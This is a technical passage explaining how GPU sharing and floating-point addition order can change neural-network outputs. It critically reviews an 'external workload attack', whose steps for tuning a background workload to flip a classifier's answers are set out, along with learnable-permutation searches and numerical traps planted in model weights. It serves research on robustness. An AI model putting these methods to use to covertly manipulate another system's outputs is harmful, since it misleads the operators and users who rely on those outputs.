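# Can other workloads on a shared GPU or cloud host change a model's outputs?

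## How processes share a GPU and why the order of additions matters

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does thousands of small calculations at once, and most large neural networks run on one or more of them. Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. Training has already fixed the model's internal numbers, so in theory the same input always gives the same output.

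A model often shares its hardware with other work. A cloud provider may rent out parts of one machine to several customers, a company may put two models on one GPU to save money, and a language-model service usually processes many users' requests together. Any program or request that shares the GPU or host machine with a model is a co-located workload, or neighbour for short. The question is whether a neighbour can change the model's answer as well as delay it.

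Under every common way of sharing a GPU, a neighbouring workload can change how long the model's computation takes. If the hardware makes no errors, it can change the output only if the result of some step in the computation depends on timing, on load, or on how much of the machine is free. Without such a step, a slow run and a fast run produce exactly the same bits.

### One kernel from launch to result

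The terms below are those of NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs for AI. Kim, Lim and colleagues point out in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that AMD and Intel use similar concepts under other names.

A program starts on the ordinary processor (CPU) and sends work to the GPU as kernels, which are programs that run on the GPU and perform tasks such as a matrix multiplication. It places each kernel in a CUDA stream, which is a queue of GPU work (CUDA is NVIDIA's programming platform). Work within one stream runs in the order the program queued it, but work in different streams may overlap. When streams overlap, according to NVIDIA's *Asynchronous Execution*, the next task to run depends on the state of the GPU's resources, so another workload on the GPU that uses up resources could plausibly change the order between streams. Where the order matters, programmers use markers called events to make one stream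 wait until another has reached a certain point. If a necessary event is missing, the program has a bug. It may read a result before the GPU has finished writing it, so its output can depend on timing.

Each kernel consists of many threads, often millions, divided into equal-sized groups called thread blocks. The GPU is made up of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with its own arithmetic circuits and a small, fast memory. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, each block runs on a single SM and usually stays there until it finishes. Within a block, threads run in groups of 32 called warps, and all threads in a warp execute the same instruction together.

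Suppose the kernel multiplies two matrices to produce a table of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, and each block computes one 128 by 128 tile, so there are 64 blocks. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 132 SMs, so at least 68 of them get no work from this kernel, which is one reason operators want to share GPUs. Each block fetches the rows and columns it needs from the GPU's memory through the L2 cache, which all SMs share. It multiplies and adds, then writes its tile back to memory. Once all the blocks are done, the stream moves on to the next kernel. After the last kernel, a copy operation returns the output to the CPU.

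NVIDIA doesn't guarantee the order in which blocks run. Its programming model requires a kernel to work correctly with its blocks in any order, whether they run in parallel or one after another. A neighbouring workload that occupies some SMs or slows down the memory can therefore change the order. This doesn't affect the result of the multiplication above, because each block has its own tile and no block adds to another's numbers. The order starts to matter when several blocks contribute to the same number.

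### Time slicing, MPS and MIG

Each process that uses the GPU has a context, which holds its address space and memory allocations, much as a CPU process does. NVIDIA offers three main ways for processes to share one GPU, and they differ in how much of the chip the processes' contexts share.

| Arrangement | Can kernels of two processes run at the same moment? | What the processes still share |
|---|---|---|
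| Time slicing | No, they take turns on the whole GPU | SMs (in turn), caches, memory capacity, power, link to the host |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Yes, possibly on the same SM | Scheduling hardware, caches, memory bandwidth and capacity, power, link to the host |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Yes, on separate SMs | Power, link to the host, one cache of address translations |

By default, processes share a GPU through time slicing, in which the scheduler gives each waiting process the whole chip for a slice of time in turn. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, kernels from different contexts cannot run simultaneously in this mode, though data copies may overlap with another process's kernels. Another process can therefore make a model wait partway through its work, but it does not compete for SMs while the model's kernels are running. It does take up memory the whole time. Schieffer,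 Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*, measured about 600 megabytes per process before the process had stored any data of its own. This memory use matters mainly when a program chooses its calculation method based on how much memory is free.

MPS is NVIDIA software that lets kernels from several processes run at once. Each process has its own address space, so one cannot simply read or overwrite another's numbers. An administrator can limit a process to a percentage of the GPU's threads, but this doesn't reserve any part of the GPU for that process. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* states that kernels from different processes may still run on the same SM, depending on how the work is distributed. On newer GPUs, MPS can also divide the SMs into static partitions, so that each process runs only on the SMs in its own partition.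 All MPS processes still share the memory system, including its bandwidth, caches and capacity, according to NVIDIA's *Concepts*.

Of the three arrangements, MPS gives a neighbour the most influence over the timing of individual blocks, but unrelated users should seldom share a GPU this way. By default, an MPS server accepts processes from only one Linux user. A fatal error in one process also brings down the others on the same GPU, which is why Schieffer and colleagues call MPS unsuitable for sharing between users. NVIDIA also warns that killing an MPS process before its GPU work finishes can leave the other processes in an undefined state, possibly causing hangs or corruption. This is a documented way for one process to spoil another's output, but it is a software failure unrelated to the order of calculations.

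MIG divides the hardware itself into as many as seven partitions, each with its own SMs, memory controllers and share of the L2 cache. The partitions are coarse, and the smallest on the H100 that Schieffer and colleagues tested had 16 of the 132 SMs and an eighth of the memory. NVIDIA promises in its *Introduction* to MIG that one client "cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients".

Work in one MIG partition can still slow work in another. Schieffer and colleagues trained a language model on a whole H100, which drew between 500 and 650 watts, and then ran seven copies in seven MIG partitions. Together the copies exceeded the card's 700-watt limit, and the GPU periodically lowered its clock frequency for all of them. They also found that a program in the smallest partition could use all the bandwidth of the link from GPU to CPU. Ting, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *An Online Fragmentation-Aware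 Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs*, note that the partitions also share a cache of memory-address translations.

A lower clock frequency makes each addition take slightly longer but does not change its result. Under any of these arrangements, though, contention can change which block finishes first.

### Why the order of additions matters

The order in which a computer adds numbers often changes the result, because the computer rounds after every step. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the effect using a decimal format that keeps three significant digits.

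Take the numbers 1230, 4 and 4. The exact total is 1238.

- Starting from the large number: 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 gives 1234 again, which again rounds to 1230. The total is 1230.
- Starting from the small numbers: 4 + 4 = 8, which needs no rounding. Then 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. The total is 1240.

Both totals follow the rules of the format, but they differ by 10. Rounding makes addition non-associative, meaning that (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). The order affects the total only when there are at least three numbers, because a + b and b + a always round to the same value.

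Real formats have more digits, so the differences are smaller. In a white paper on floating-point arithmetic, NVIDIA adds three numbers, each slightly above 2, 1 and 8 respectively, in standard 32-bit precision. One grouping gives a total one unit higher in the last binary digit than the other, a difference of about one part in eleven million. Neither total is exact, but both comply with the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. Adding more numbers makes more totals possible. Thinking Machines added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, all of them tiny. Models commonly use 16-bit formats to save memory and time. One of these, bfloat16, has only eight binary digits of precision, so its rounding errors are closer in size to those in the three-digit example.

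### Fixed trees and atomic additions

A reduction is an operation that combines many numbers into one, such as a sum. Neural networks perform many reductions, because each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products. When a GPU splits a reduction across several blocks, each block produces a partial sum. There are two common ways to combine these partial sums.

One is the atomic addition, in which all blocks add their partial sums to the same place in memory. The hardware makes sure that no addition gets lost, but it doesn't fix the order, which depends on which thread arrives first. The three numbers above could be the partial sums of three blocks, each added to a running total that starts at zero. If the block with 1230 arrives first or second, the total comes to 1230. If it arrives last, the two fours have already combined to 8, and the total comes to 1240.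 A neighbour that slows down the SM on which that block runs can move it from first place to last, and so change the model's sum without reading or overwriting any of the model's data.

The other way is to fix the order in advance. NVIDIA described in 2026 how CUB, its library of basic GPU operations, does this by default. Each thread first adds up its own elements. The threads of a warp then combine their results, the warps of a block combine theirs, and each block ends with one partial sum. A second kernel adds up the partial sums of all the blocks. The additions form a tree whose shape does not depend on how fast any thread runs. In the example, even if the block with 1230 finishes late, the second kernel waits for all three partial sums and adds them in the same order as always, so the neighbour only slows the model down.

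Programmers use atomic additions for speed. NVIDIA reports that CUB's optional atomic version is typically faster, especially for small inputs, because a single kernel does the whole job. But the gain seems slight for most neural network operations. Thinking Machines describes the performance penalty for avoiding atomic additions as negligible in the vast majority of cases, for two reasons. First, there are often so many separate sums to compute that each SM can take whole sums without splitting any. Second, when a sum must be split, adding the parts in a fixed order takes little extra time. For example, five blocks can each add 20 of 100 elements, and a short clean-up step then adds the five partial sums.

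Thinking Machines argues that a typical pass through a language model contains no atomic additions, which are the ones whose order depends on when threads finish. If so, the random finishing order of GPU threads can't explain why language models give varying answers, though it is a popular explanation. In the company's demonstration, the same matrix multiplication was repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, and no entry in the result changed. No other workload was deliberately run alongside it, so by itself the test shows only that the GPU's own concurrency didn't change the sums. The structure of the kernels is a better reason to expect the same result on a busy GPU, because if no addition depends on arrival order, it should not matter which workload causes delays. Thinking Machines says atomic additions remain attractive in some cases, naming an operation that adds values to scattered positions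 in a table and a widely used routine for training (not inference). It also concedes that some matrix-multiplication routines lack a fixed order.

### Repeatable, and still dependent on others

Run-to-run determinism means the same program with the same inputs on the same hardware gives bitwise identical results each time. A kernel that adds numbers in a fixed tree has this property, but one that uses floating-point atomic additions generally does not.

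NVIDIA gives this guarantee only for the same input, the same GPU and the same launch configuration, meaning the number and size of the thread blocks. Changing the number of blocks changes the shape of the tree, which may then round to a different total. A fixed tree stops the order of arrival from affecting the total. But if software chooses a kernel or its configuration based on which resources are free, or by timing several candidates, another workload could still influence that choice and therefore the total, even though each candidate is deterministic.

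A server's load affects how many requests it processes together, because GPUs work most efficiently on many inputs at once and the server gathers waiting requests into a batch. A computation is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on how many others are processed with it. Matrix multiplication on a GPU is not automatically batch-invariant, even though each row of the result depends mathematically only on its own row of the input. Thinking Machines demonstrates this with a short script that multiplies a single row by a large matrix, then multiplies a batch of 2,048 rows, beginning with that same row, by the same matrix. The two results for the shared row should be equal, but they differ by as much as 1,669.25. The difference is this large because the script's inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000, so each entry is a sum of 4,096 positive and negative products of up to a million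 in size.

The script also gives 1,669.25 every time one runs it on the same machine with the same software. Each of the two multiplications is perfectly repeatable, so the system has run-to-run determinism and lacks batch invariance. (In short, the library adds up the products in a different order for a small batch than for a large one.)

Whether to call such a server deterministic depends on what counts as its input. For the operator, the input is the whole set of requests, and the same set gives the same outputs. An individual user sends one request without knowing about the others, and the answer can vary with the traffic because other users' requests change the arithmetic. This happens without any race between threads or contention for an SM.

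### When a small change can alter the answer

The differences so far are all small changes in intermediate numbers. Most of them don't change the model's answer, because the final step usually turns scores into a choice. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, and a language model without random sampling does the same with tokens, the word fragments from which it builds its text. The answer changes only if a different class or token ends up with the highest score.

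The decision margin, m = s₁ − s₂, is the gap between the highest score, s₁, and the second highest, s₂. If a disturbance moves every score up or down by less than m/2, the choice cannot change. The score that was highest stays above s₁ − m/2, and every other score stays below s₂ + m/2. Both bounds equal the midpoint between s₁ and s₂, so the highest score remains the highest. *FragileFlow* (2026), a paper on the robustness of large models, proves the same condition in a slightly more general form, showing that if no score moves by more than ε, the margin shrinks by at most 2ε.

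For example, an image classifier gives "cat" a score of 2.31, "fox" 2.27 and "dog" 1.40. The top two scores differ by 0.04, so the answer can change only if a different order of additions moves a score by more than half of that, 0.02. If each score moves by at most 0.01, cat scores at least 2.30 and fox at most 2.28, so the answer stays "cat". If the scores can move by 0.03, cat might fall to 2.28 while fox rises to 2.30, and the answer becomes "fox". "Dog" could win only if a score moved by more than 0.455.

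A movement larger than half the margin makes a change possible but does not force one. If cat and fox both rise by 0.03, the gap between them stays the same and so does the output. The output changes only when another candidate gains on the top one by more than the gap between them, which is the exact condition *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states for language models. Measurements in *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), a study of text classifiers, fit this well. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered 375 labels, and in every case the margin was at most twice the movement, both measured in probabilities. Of all the predictions with margins at most twice the movement, 56.5% changed. The rate of changes fell from 30.6% among predictions with a margin below 0.01 to 0.18% among those with a margin of 0.25 or more.

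Predictions can also flip more easily when there are more classes, because the probability is spread more thinly and the top two classes tend to be closer together. On a task that sorts film reviews into five grades, the same change of batch flipped between 6.2% and 7.8% of predictions, even though the scores drifted only about half as far as on a version with two grades.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares a language model's margin at each token with the shift in that margin when the same model runs on a different type of GPU. Between two of the GPU types tested, a method that does the arithmetic in 32-bit precision reduces the median shift to 0.000018 on the model's logarithmic scale, about three and a half orders of magnitude less than without it. That implies a shift of roughly 0.06 without the method, enough to change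 the choice between the cat and the fox. These figures come from a change of hardware, and a neighbour that only reorders some additions may produce shifts of a different size. But they suggest that ordinary rounding differences can decide a nearly tied choice. One such choice can change the rest of the text, since every later token builds on the ones before.

The margin condition doesn't limit how far a score can move. Rounding differences usually move scores only slightly, but a flipped bit in memory, or a buffer that a kernel reads too early, can move a score by almost any amount. A wide margin offers little protection against such errors.

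## A background workload that flips classifications: the external workload attack

In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) describe an "external workload attack", in which they ran a second program on the same GPU as a classifier and tuned it until the classifier gave wrong answers to a fixed input. This is the most direct evidence that another workload can change a model's output. The second program only multiplies matrices and never touches the model's memory. They attribute the wrong answers to a change in the order of the classifier's additions. Two of the six authors work at Groq, which makes AI chips that follow a schedule fixed in advance and so don't have this problem. The others work at ETH Zurich, Georgia Tech and Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

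### A classifier made of a single sum

They began with about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each of 1,000 input numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "positive" if the total reaches a threshold b and "negative" otherwise:

f(x) = 1 if w·x ≥ b, and 0 if not.

With b set to zero, the decision boundary consists of the inputs whose exact total is zero. Rounding error alone determines the class of these inputs.

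The weights are (999, −1, −1, …, −1) divided by √(1,000 × 999), which makes the first weight about 0.9995 and each of the others about −0.001. If every input number is 1, the exact total is zero, but the computed total can depend on when the large product is added, because rounding is coarser when the running total is further from zero. If the large product is added first, the running total starts near 1 and shrinks towards zero, so the rounding is coarsest at the start. If it is added last, the running total starts at zero and the small products take it to nearly −1, so the rounding is finest at the start.

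Shanmugavelu and colleagues chose these weights to cut the number of distinct orders from 1,000 factorial to 1,000, one for each position of the large product. That works only if the 999 small products are equal, as they are when every input number is 1. But the researchers drew their inputs from a normal distribution, so the products would differ and there would be many more distinct orders. Their "all possible permutations" is therefore more safely read as all the orders they tested.

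Across those tested orders, the total for an input on the boundary ranged over roughly ±3 × 10⁻⁹. In 1,000 runs of the same sum on an H100, with the GPU determining the order, the total stayed within about ±0.9 × 10⁻⁹, less than a third of that range.

Next they moved the input away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹² and counted how often it still landed in the wrong class. The weights have a combined length of one, so n steps change the exact total by n × 10⁻¹². Among the tested orders, flips became rarer as n grew and stopped at n = 2,400 (a distance of 2.4 × 10⁻⁹). In 1,000 ordinary runs, flips stopped at n = 700 (0.7 × 10⁻⁹). These distances roughly match the two spreads.

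The spreads are hard to reconcile with the stated double precision, which keeps about 16 decimal digits, according to *Numerical accuracy* (2026) in the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used neural-network framework. In an earlier paper, *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024), most of the same team shuffled sums of 1,000 double-precision numbers. Those totals moved by only 2 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, more than half a million times less than 3 × 10⁻⁹.

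A rough calculation supports this. If the input numbers are typically around 1 in size, the absolute values of the products add up to about 0.8. Each of the 999 additions can then be off by at most about 10⁻¹⁶, so the total can be off by at most about 10⁻¹³. Even the first step of 10⁻¹² would therefore have moved the input too far for any reordering to flip its classification. Either the inputs were tens of thousands of times larger than this or some of the arithmetic ran in lower precision, and the paper doesn't specify which. The comparison between tested orders and ordinary runs still holds if both used the same numbers and format, but the absolute distances mean little.

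### Searching for the right workload

The attack on one input goes as follows.

1. The attacker picks the input and the class the model should wrongly output.
2. A separate process on the same GPU multiplies square matrices with k rows and k columns while the model runs.
3. The model classifies the same input 1,000 times, and the attacker records how often it outputs the chosen class.
4. A method called Bayesian optimisation proposes a new k. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks a size that looks promising or that it knows little about.
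5. After 100 rounds of steps 2 to 4, the attacker keeps the best k and runs 1,000 fresh inferences with it.

The fresh inferences are needed because the best of 100 noisy scores is partly due to luck, and a new sample removes that advantage. The paper gives the choice of k as {1,000, 10,000}, which presumably means the range between these values, since choosing between two sizes would not take 100 rounds of optimisation.

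In the reported results, the linear classifier output the chosen class at least 82.7% of the time for all inputs while the tuned workload was running, until the attack stopped working at n = 2,400. None of the tested addition orders flipped the classification at that point either, as expected if the workload affects outputs only by changing the order of additions. The researchers also attacked the classifier on an older NVIDIA GPU (the V100) and an AMD GPU (the MI250). The search converged similarly on each, but the best matrix size depended on the GPU family.

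The results beyond n = 700 matter most. The input, the weights and the number format are all fixed, so only the order of additions can change the total. An input 1,500 steps from the boundary flips only if the total is off by at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, and no ordinary run was off by more than about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹. The workload must therefore have produced orders that did not appear in the ordinary runs. By contrast, an input 500 steps from the boundary already flips in some ordinary runs, so another workload could make it flip more often just by making an existing order more common.

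Those orders may also occur on a quiet GPU. A flip that happens in 0.3% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs, so the ordinary runs show only that such flips are rarer than about 3 in 1,000. An increase from that rate to 827 in 1,000 is still very large. An operator who repeats an inference 1,000 times on a quiet GPU and gets the same answer each time could still get a different answer on a busy one.

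### The attack on a graph neural network

A classifier that computes a single sum, with inputs placed on its boundary, is unrealistic, so the paper also reports attacks on a graph neural network, which classifies items, called nodes, using the links between them. The main example uses CORA, a standard dataset of 2,708 scientific publications linked by 5,429 citations. Each publication is described by 1,433 numbers, and the network must assign it to one of seven classes.

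The model was a ten-layer GraphSAGE, a common type of graph neural network. Each layer updates every node's numbers using the sum or average of its neighbours' numbers. PyTorch Geometric, a popular library for such networks, combines the neighbours' numbers with an operation called scatter_reduce, which by default uses atomic additions to compute each node's total.

The experiment used 100 copies of the network, all trained from the same starting weights. The copies ended up different because training also used atomic additions. Each copy was then tested on 500 nodes on an H100, in single precision, under several conditions.

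- For a deterministic control, they rewrote the gathering step so that its order was fixed.
- With atomic additions and no added workload, they ran 10,000 inferences and counted a node as wrong if even one of them misclassified it.
- For the attack, they tuned a matrix multiplication as before, this time to push a node into its second most probable class. They counted the attack as a success if at least 75% of 1,000 repeated inferences were wrong.

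They also stopped the software from switching between kernels, so that a change of algorithm could not explain a flip.

They repeated all of this on inputs deliberately altered to make the model fail. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) changes the input in one step, in the direction that most increases the model's error. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes several such steps. Their "targeted attack" pushes the input towards the decision boundary, and random noise serves as a baseline. Epsilon sets the size of the change. The table shows six of the 21 cases, those with the largest drops or of most interest. The counts are averages over the 100 models, and "±" marks the standard deviation between models.

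| Change to the input | Correct out of 500, fixed order | Correct under the workload attack | Drop in nodes | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 ± 9 | 403 ± 8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| FGSM, epsilon 0.1 | 340 ± 9 | 328 ± 9 | 12 | 2.4 | 3.5% |
| PGD, epsilon 0.01 | 326 ± 9 | 313 ± 7 | 13 | 2.6 | 4.0% |
| PGD, epsilon 0.1 | 301 ± 9 | 292 ± 15 | 9 | 1.8 | 3.0% |
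| Random noise, epsilon 0.1 | 402 ± 9 | 389 ± 20 | 13 | 2.6 | 3.2% |
| Targeted, epsilon 0.01 | 316 ± 9 | 303 ± 21 | 13 | 2.6 | 4.1% |

In the other 15 cases the drop was five nodes or fewer, and in eight of them it was zero.

With atomic additions but no workload, the average number of correct nodes equalled the fixed-order figure in all 21 cases. So 10,000 ordinary runs of each model produced no extra errors on average, even though a single wrong run would have counted. Adding the workload made up to 13 more nodes fail at least 75% of the time. The same argument applies to the linear classifier beyond n = 700, but here it rests on ten times as many ordinary runs. Shanmugavelu and colleagues report that the workload increased how consistently a node fails by at least three orders of magnitude.

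The 75% threshold is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and the result depends on it. With a threshold of 85%, the attack never worked on the graph network, and with a threshold of 20% it always worked. In every success in the table, therefore, the model was wrong in at least 75% of runs but no more than about 85%. An operator who reran the model under such a workload and took a majority vote would still get the wrong answer, but would see that the runs disagreed.

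### The headline figure of 4.6%

Shanmugavelu and colleagues write in the abstract of their first version (March 2025) that ignoring machine-level details can overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%. In the body they attribute this figure to the workload attack on targeted inputs with epsilon 0.01, but their table doesn't support that. In the row for that attack, the number of correct nodes falls from 316 to 303, which is 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of the nodes that were correct before. A drop of 4.6 points would be 23 nodes, and a relative drop of 4.6% would be 14 or 15. No row shows either under the workload attack. The closest match, a fall from 301 to 287 (4.65%), comes from a different method, the learnable permutations described below, on PGD inputs. The abstract of the August 2025 revision gives the number without the percent sign.

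When the model's inputs are unaltered, the background workload lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or two nodes in 500. The larger drops occur when the workload is combined with a changed input, and the changed input causes most of the damage in those cases. Targeted changes at epsilon 0.01 made the model misclassify 89 more nodes before any workload started, and the workload added 13.

Many of the drops are small compared with the standard deviations, but those describe how much the 100 models differ from one another. The standard error of their average is about ten times smaller. If the two columns were independent samples, the fall from 316 ± 9 to 303 ± 21 would be between five and six standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. By the same calculation, the fall from 405 to 403 is under two standard errors, which is weak evidence. A better test would compare each model with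 itself and report the spread of the 100 individual drops, but the table doesn't give this.

The paper instead takes the large standard deviation for unaltered inputs as evidence that those inputs are vulnerable to reordering. But the spread is also ±9 in the fixed-order column, where the order of additions during inference can't vary. That spread must come from training, which gave the models different weights.

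Some of the pattern across rows is also odd. With random noise, the workload causes a drop of two nodes at epsilon 0.00001, none at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, and 13 at 0.1. The authors describe random noise as minimally affected, yet the 13-node drop equals the largest in the table. Random noise should move some nodes towards the decision boundary and others away from it, so it isn't clear why the number close enough for rounding error to flip would fall to zero and then jump.

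The number of flips is surprisingly high. An answer can change only if a score moves by more than half the decision margin. In 2024, Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that atomic additions changed the outputs of a two-layer GraphSAGE model on the same dataset by a relative average of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. If the scores are around 1 in size, such a shift can flip only nodes with a margin below about 5 × 10⁻⁶. If margins were spread evenly between 0 and 1, roughly one node in 190,000 would have a margin that small, which is far fewer than two in 500, let alone 13 in 500.

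Several things could explain this gap. Ten layers may amplify rounding differences much more than two, an average can hide a few large shifts, and the tuned workload may cause summation orders with larger rounding differences than ordinary runs do. Tiny margins are easy to explain for targeted inputs, because someone has pushed them towards the decision boundary, but random noise doesn't push inputs that way. The sums are also short, since a publication in CORA has only about four links on average, which leaves little to reorder. The margins of the flipped nodes would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't report them.

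### Learnable permutations

Running the model repeatedly to find harmful orders is slow and covers only the orders that one GPU happens to produce. The paper therefore also searches for harmful orders directly, using a method called learnable permutations.

A permutation matrix is a table of zeros and ones that rearranges a list. One output of a layer is the sum of the products w₁x₁, w₂x₂ and so on. The method multiplies the list of these products by a permutation matrix P, then adds them in the new order. It searches for the P that makes the model's error as large as possible while the weights and the input stay fixed.

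Standard optimisation can't gradually adjust the zeros and ones in P, so the attack temporarily replaces P with a table of fractions, using a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. It adjusts the fractions for 1,000 steps in the direction that raises the error. The Hungarian algorithm, an assignment procedure, then turns the fractions back into a true permutation. The last step is to run the model with that order and check whether the answer is wrong.

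This last check shows only that the order produces a wrong answer when the computer adds the numbers that way. In the graph network, learnable permutations reduced the number of correct nodes by at least as much as the workload attack did in every row, and by up to seven more. With unaltered inputs, 402 nodes stayed correct under learnable permutations and 403 under the workload attack. Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that the method gives a useful estimate of the worst case without tens of thousands of repeated runs.

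It does not show that a GPU would ever use the order it finds. The authors assume that any order is possible, which they state in the abstract of the first version but not in the revised one. Real kernels are more constrained. Suppose a kernel splits 1,000 products among ten blocks, adds up each block's share in a fixed tree, and combines the ten partial sums with atomic additions. Only the ten partial sums can change places, which gives about 3.6 million orders. The number of ways to arrange 1,000 separate products has more than 2,500 digits. A search over all of them will mostly find orders that this kernel can't produce, no matter what another workload does.

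Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a possible order of addition may not occur in practice. They planted small traps in an image classifier that would make it fail if the computer added certain numbers in certain orders. One trap adds 512 ones, then adds 16,777,216 and subtracts it. In single precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives back 16,777,216, because that format can't represent 16,777,217. The trap is triggered only if the large number comes first or second, because then all the ones are lost and the result is 0. This never happened in eight combinations of software, processor and batch size, and accuracy stayed at 98.11%. Two traps that were easier to trigger did cut accuracy to 0.11% in some of the combinations.

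The method also isn't guaranteed to find the worst order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the largest or smallest total is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is likely to solve every case. Gradients also provide no direct information about which order rounds badly, because any true permutation leaves the exact sum unchanged and the usual software computes gradients from the exact formula, ignoring rounding. They may still suggest useful candidates for the final check, but Szász and colleagues don't report the natural comparison with a random search of the same length. The estimate can therefore err in both directions, by including orders that the hardware can't reach and by missing worse ones.

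### What the attack needs

The attack works only on inputs that are already close to a decision boundary. The linear experiment used inputs deliberately placed there, and beyond n = 2,400 the attack had no effect. In the graph network, more than 99% of the correctly classified, unaltered nodes kept their classification. An attacker who can also alter the input has more options, but can usually do more damage by altering the input than by running a background workload, as the targeted row shows.

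The traps that Szász and colleagues planted in model weights turn a rounding difference into a complete failure, however wide the original margin. If someone planted such a trap in a sum that uses atomic additions, a neighbouring workload could in principle trigger it. This is an inference, because Szász and colleagues triggered their traps by changing the software, the processor or the batch size, with no neighbouring workload involved.

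The attack also needs additions that happen in whatever order the values arrive. The experiments used graph networks for this reason, and the paper's claim that the results carry over to other architectures goes beyond what was tested. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* notes that matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation in many other models, typically give the same result from run to run on a single device. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested PyTorch's documented non-deterministic operations on an H100 in 2024, with 10,000 runs, only nine varied. These were mostly operations that add or copy values to scattered positions, along with running totals and a type of convolution that enlarges its input.

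Where a fixed-order version exists, using it should remove the weakness, but it is slower. In the same 2024 tests, one inference of the two-layer GraphSAGE model took 3.92 milliseconds with a fixed order and 2.17 without. According to the paper describing the attack, switching to a fixed order isn't a general solution for graph networks, because it takes a lot of rewriting and may not preserve both function and speed.

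A full search also requires 100,000 inferences on a single input, plus 1,000 to confirm the result, and the attacker must see the answer each time. For the graph network, the search settled in under 80 rounds, which is still up to 80,000 inferences. At 2.17 milliseconds each, 100,000 inferences take a little under four minutes, not counting the delay from the workload itself. This is feasible if the attacker can query the model freely with the same input. If the model sees the input only once, as with a camera frame, the attacker would have to tune the workload size beforehand on an identical GPU and model, and nobody has shown that a size tuned this way works on the victim's machine.

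The search may also have to start again for each input. In both experiments, the best matrix size varied erratically with the input, and the paper leaves the explanation to future work because no tool exists to inspect how the GPU schedules its work. Without an explanation, an attacker can't predict which way a given workload will shift a model's output. The paper suggests that other cloud users' ordinary workloads might trigger the effect by accident. Since the attack needed a tuned matrix size, untuned workloads would presumably trigger it much less often, though the paper gives no success rate for them.

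It is also unclear how the two processes shared the GPU. By default, separate processes take turns, and the paper doesn't mention MPS. If they were taking turns, the background process could only interrupt the model's kernel or change what it found in the caches. In the paper's direct measurements of operation order, the background multiplication ran in another CUDA stream of the same program, where it can overlap with the model's kernel. Those measurements support the general mechanism, but they don't show how a separate process produced the flips.

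The table does not include the fixed-order network with the tuned workload running, which would be the most useful test to add. If the workload acts only by reordering additions, that network should give exactly the same answers with and without it. Any change in its answers would have to come from something else, such as a synchronisation bug that appears only under load.

There seems to be no published replication of the attack so far, and later papers cite the work for narrower points. Szász and colleagues cite it as showing that a different order of operations can change a classification, and don't mention the neighbouring workload. *Accelerating the Mitigation* cites the 2024 study on how rounding errors grow in long sums. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), a paper on running models on small devices, cites the group for run-to-run variation caused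 by atomic additions. The attack paper refers readers to a public code repository for the other datasets, models and GPUs, so the printed evidence for the attack on a real network comes from one model design, one dataset and one type of GPU.

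## Measuring how sharing changes the order of operations on the GPU

The flipped classifications are only indirect evidence that a neighbour changes the order of additions, so in a separate experiment Shanmugavelu and colleagues recorded the order itself, with and without another workload on the GPU. The order varied a lot from run to run, but the other workload seems to have added little to the variation. That workload was also part of the same program as the sum, whereas the attack used separate processes, which NVIDIA GPUs schedule quite differently.

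### Recording the order of a sum

The test program adds up a million double-precision numbers. Each thread block sums part of the list and atomically adds its result to a shared running total. To recover the order of these additions, the researchers recorded the running total after each block's update. All the numbers are positive, so the total only grows, and sorting the recorded totals from smallest to largest gives the order in which the blocks arrived. For example, suppose blocks A, B and C have partial sums of 5, 9 and 3, and the totals recorded after their updates are 8, 17 and 3. Then the blocks arrived in the order C, A, B.

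The experiment used 20 lists of random numbers and ran each test ten times. The sum ran either alone or alongside a double-precision matrix multiplication in a different CUDA stream. Recording the totals takes a little time, which may change the order of addition, but this applies to both conditions.

They compared the orders using Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are. It looks at every pair of items and checks whether both rankings put the same one first. If the rankings agree on C pairs and disagree on D pairs, then

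τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0 on average.

Four blocks form six pairs. If they arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 in one run and 2, 1, 3, 4 in another, only blocks 1 and 2 switch order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If block 4 instead arrives first in the second run, giving 4, 1, 2, 3, three pairs switch order and τ is 0. For any two orders, the share of pairs that switch is (1 − τ)/2.

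### A small shift on the GH200

The main results come from the GH200, an NVIDIA product that combines a GPU of the H100 generation with a CPU.

| Runs compared | Lowest τ | Highest τ | Typical τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum alone, compared with sum alone | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.66 (most common value) |
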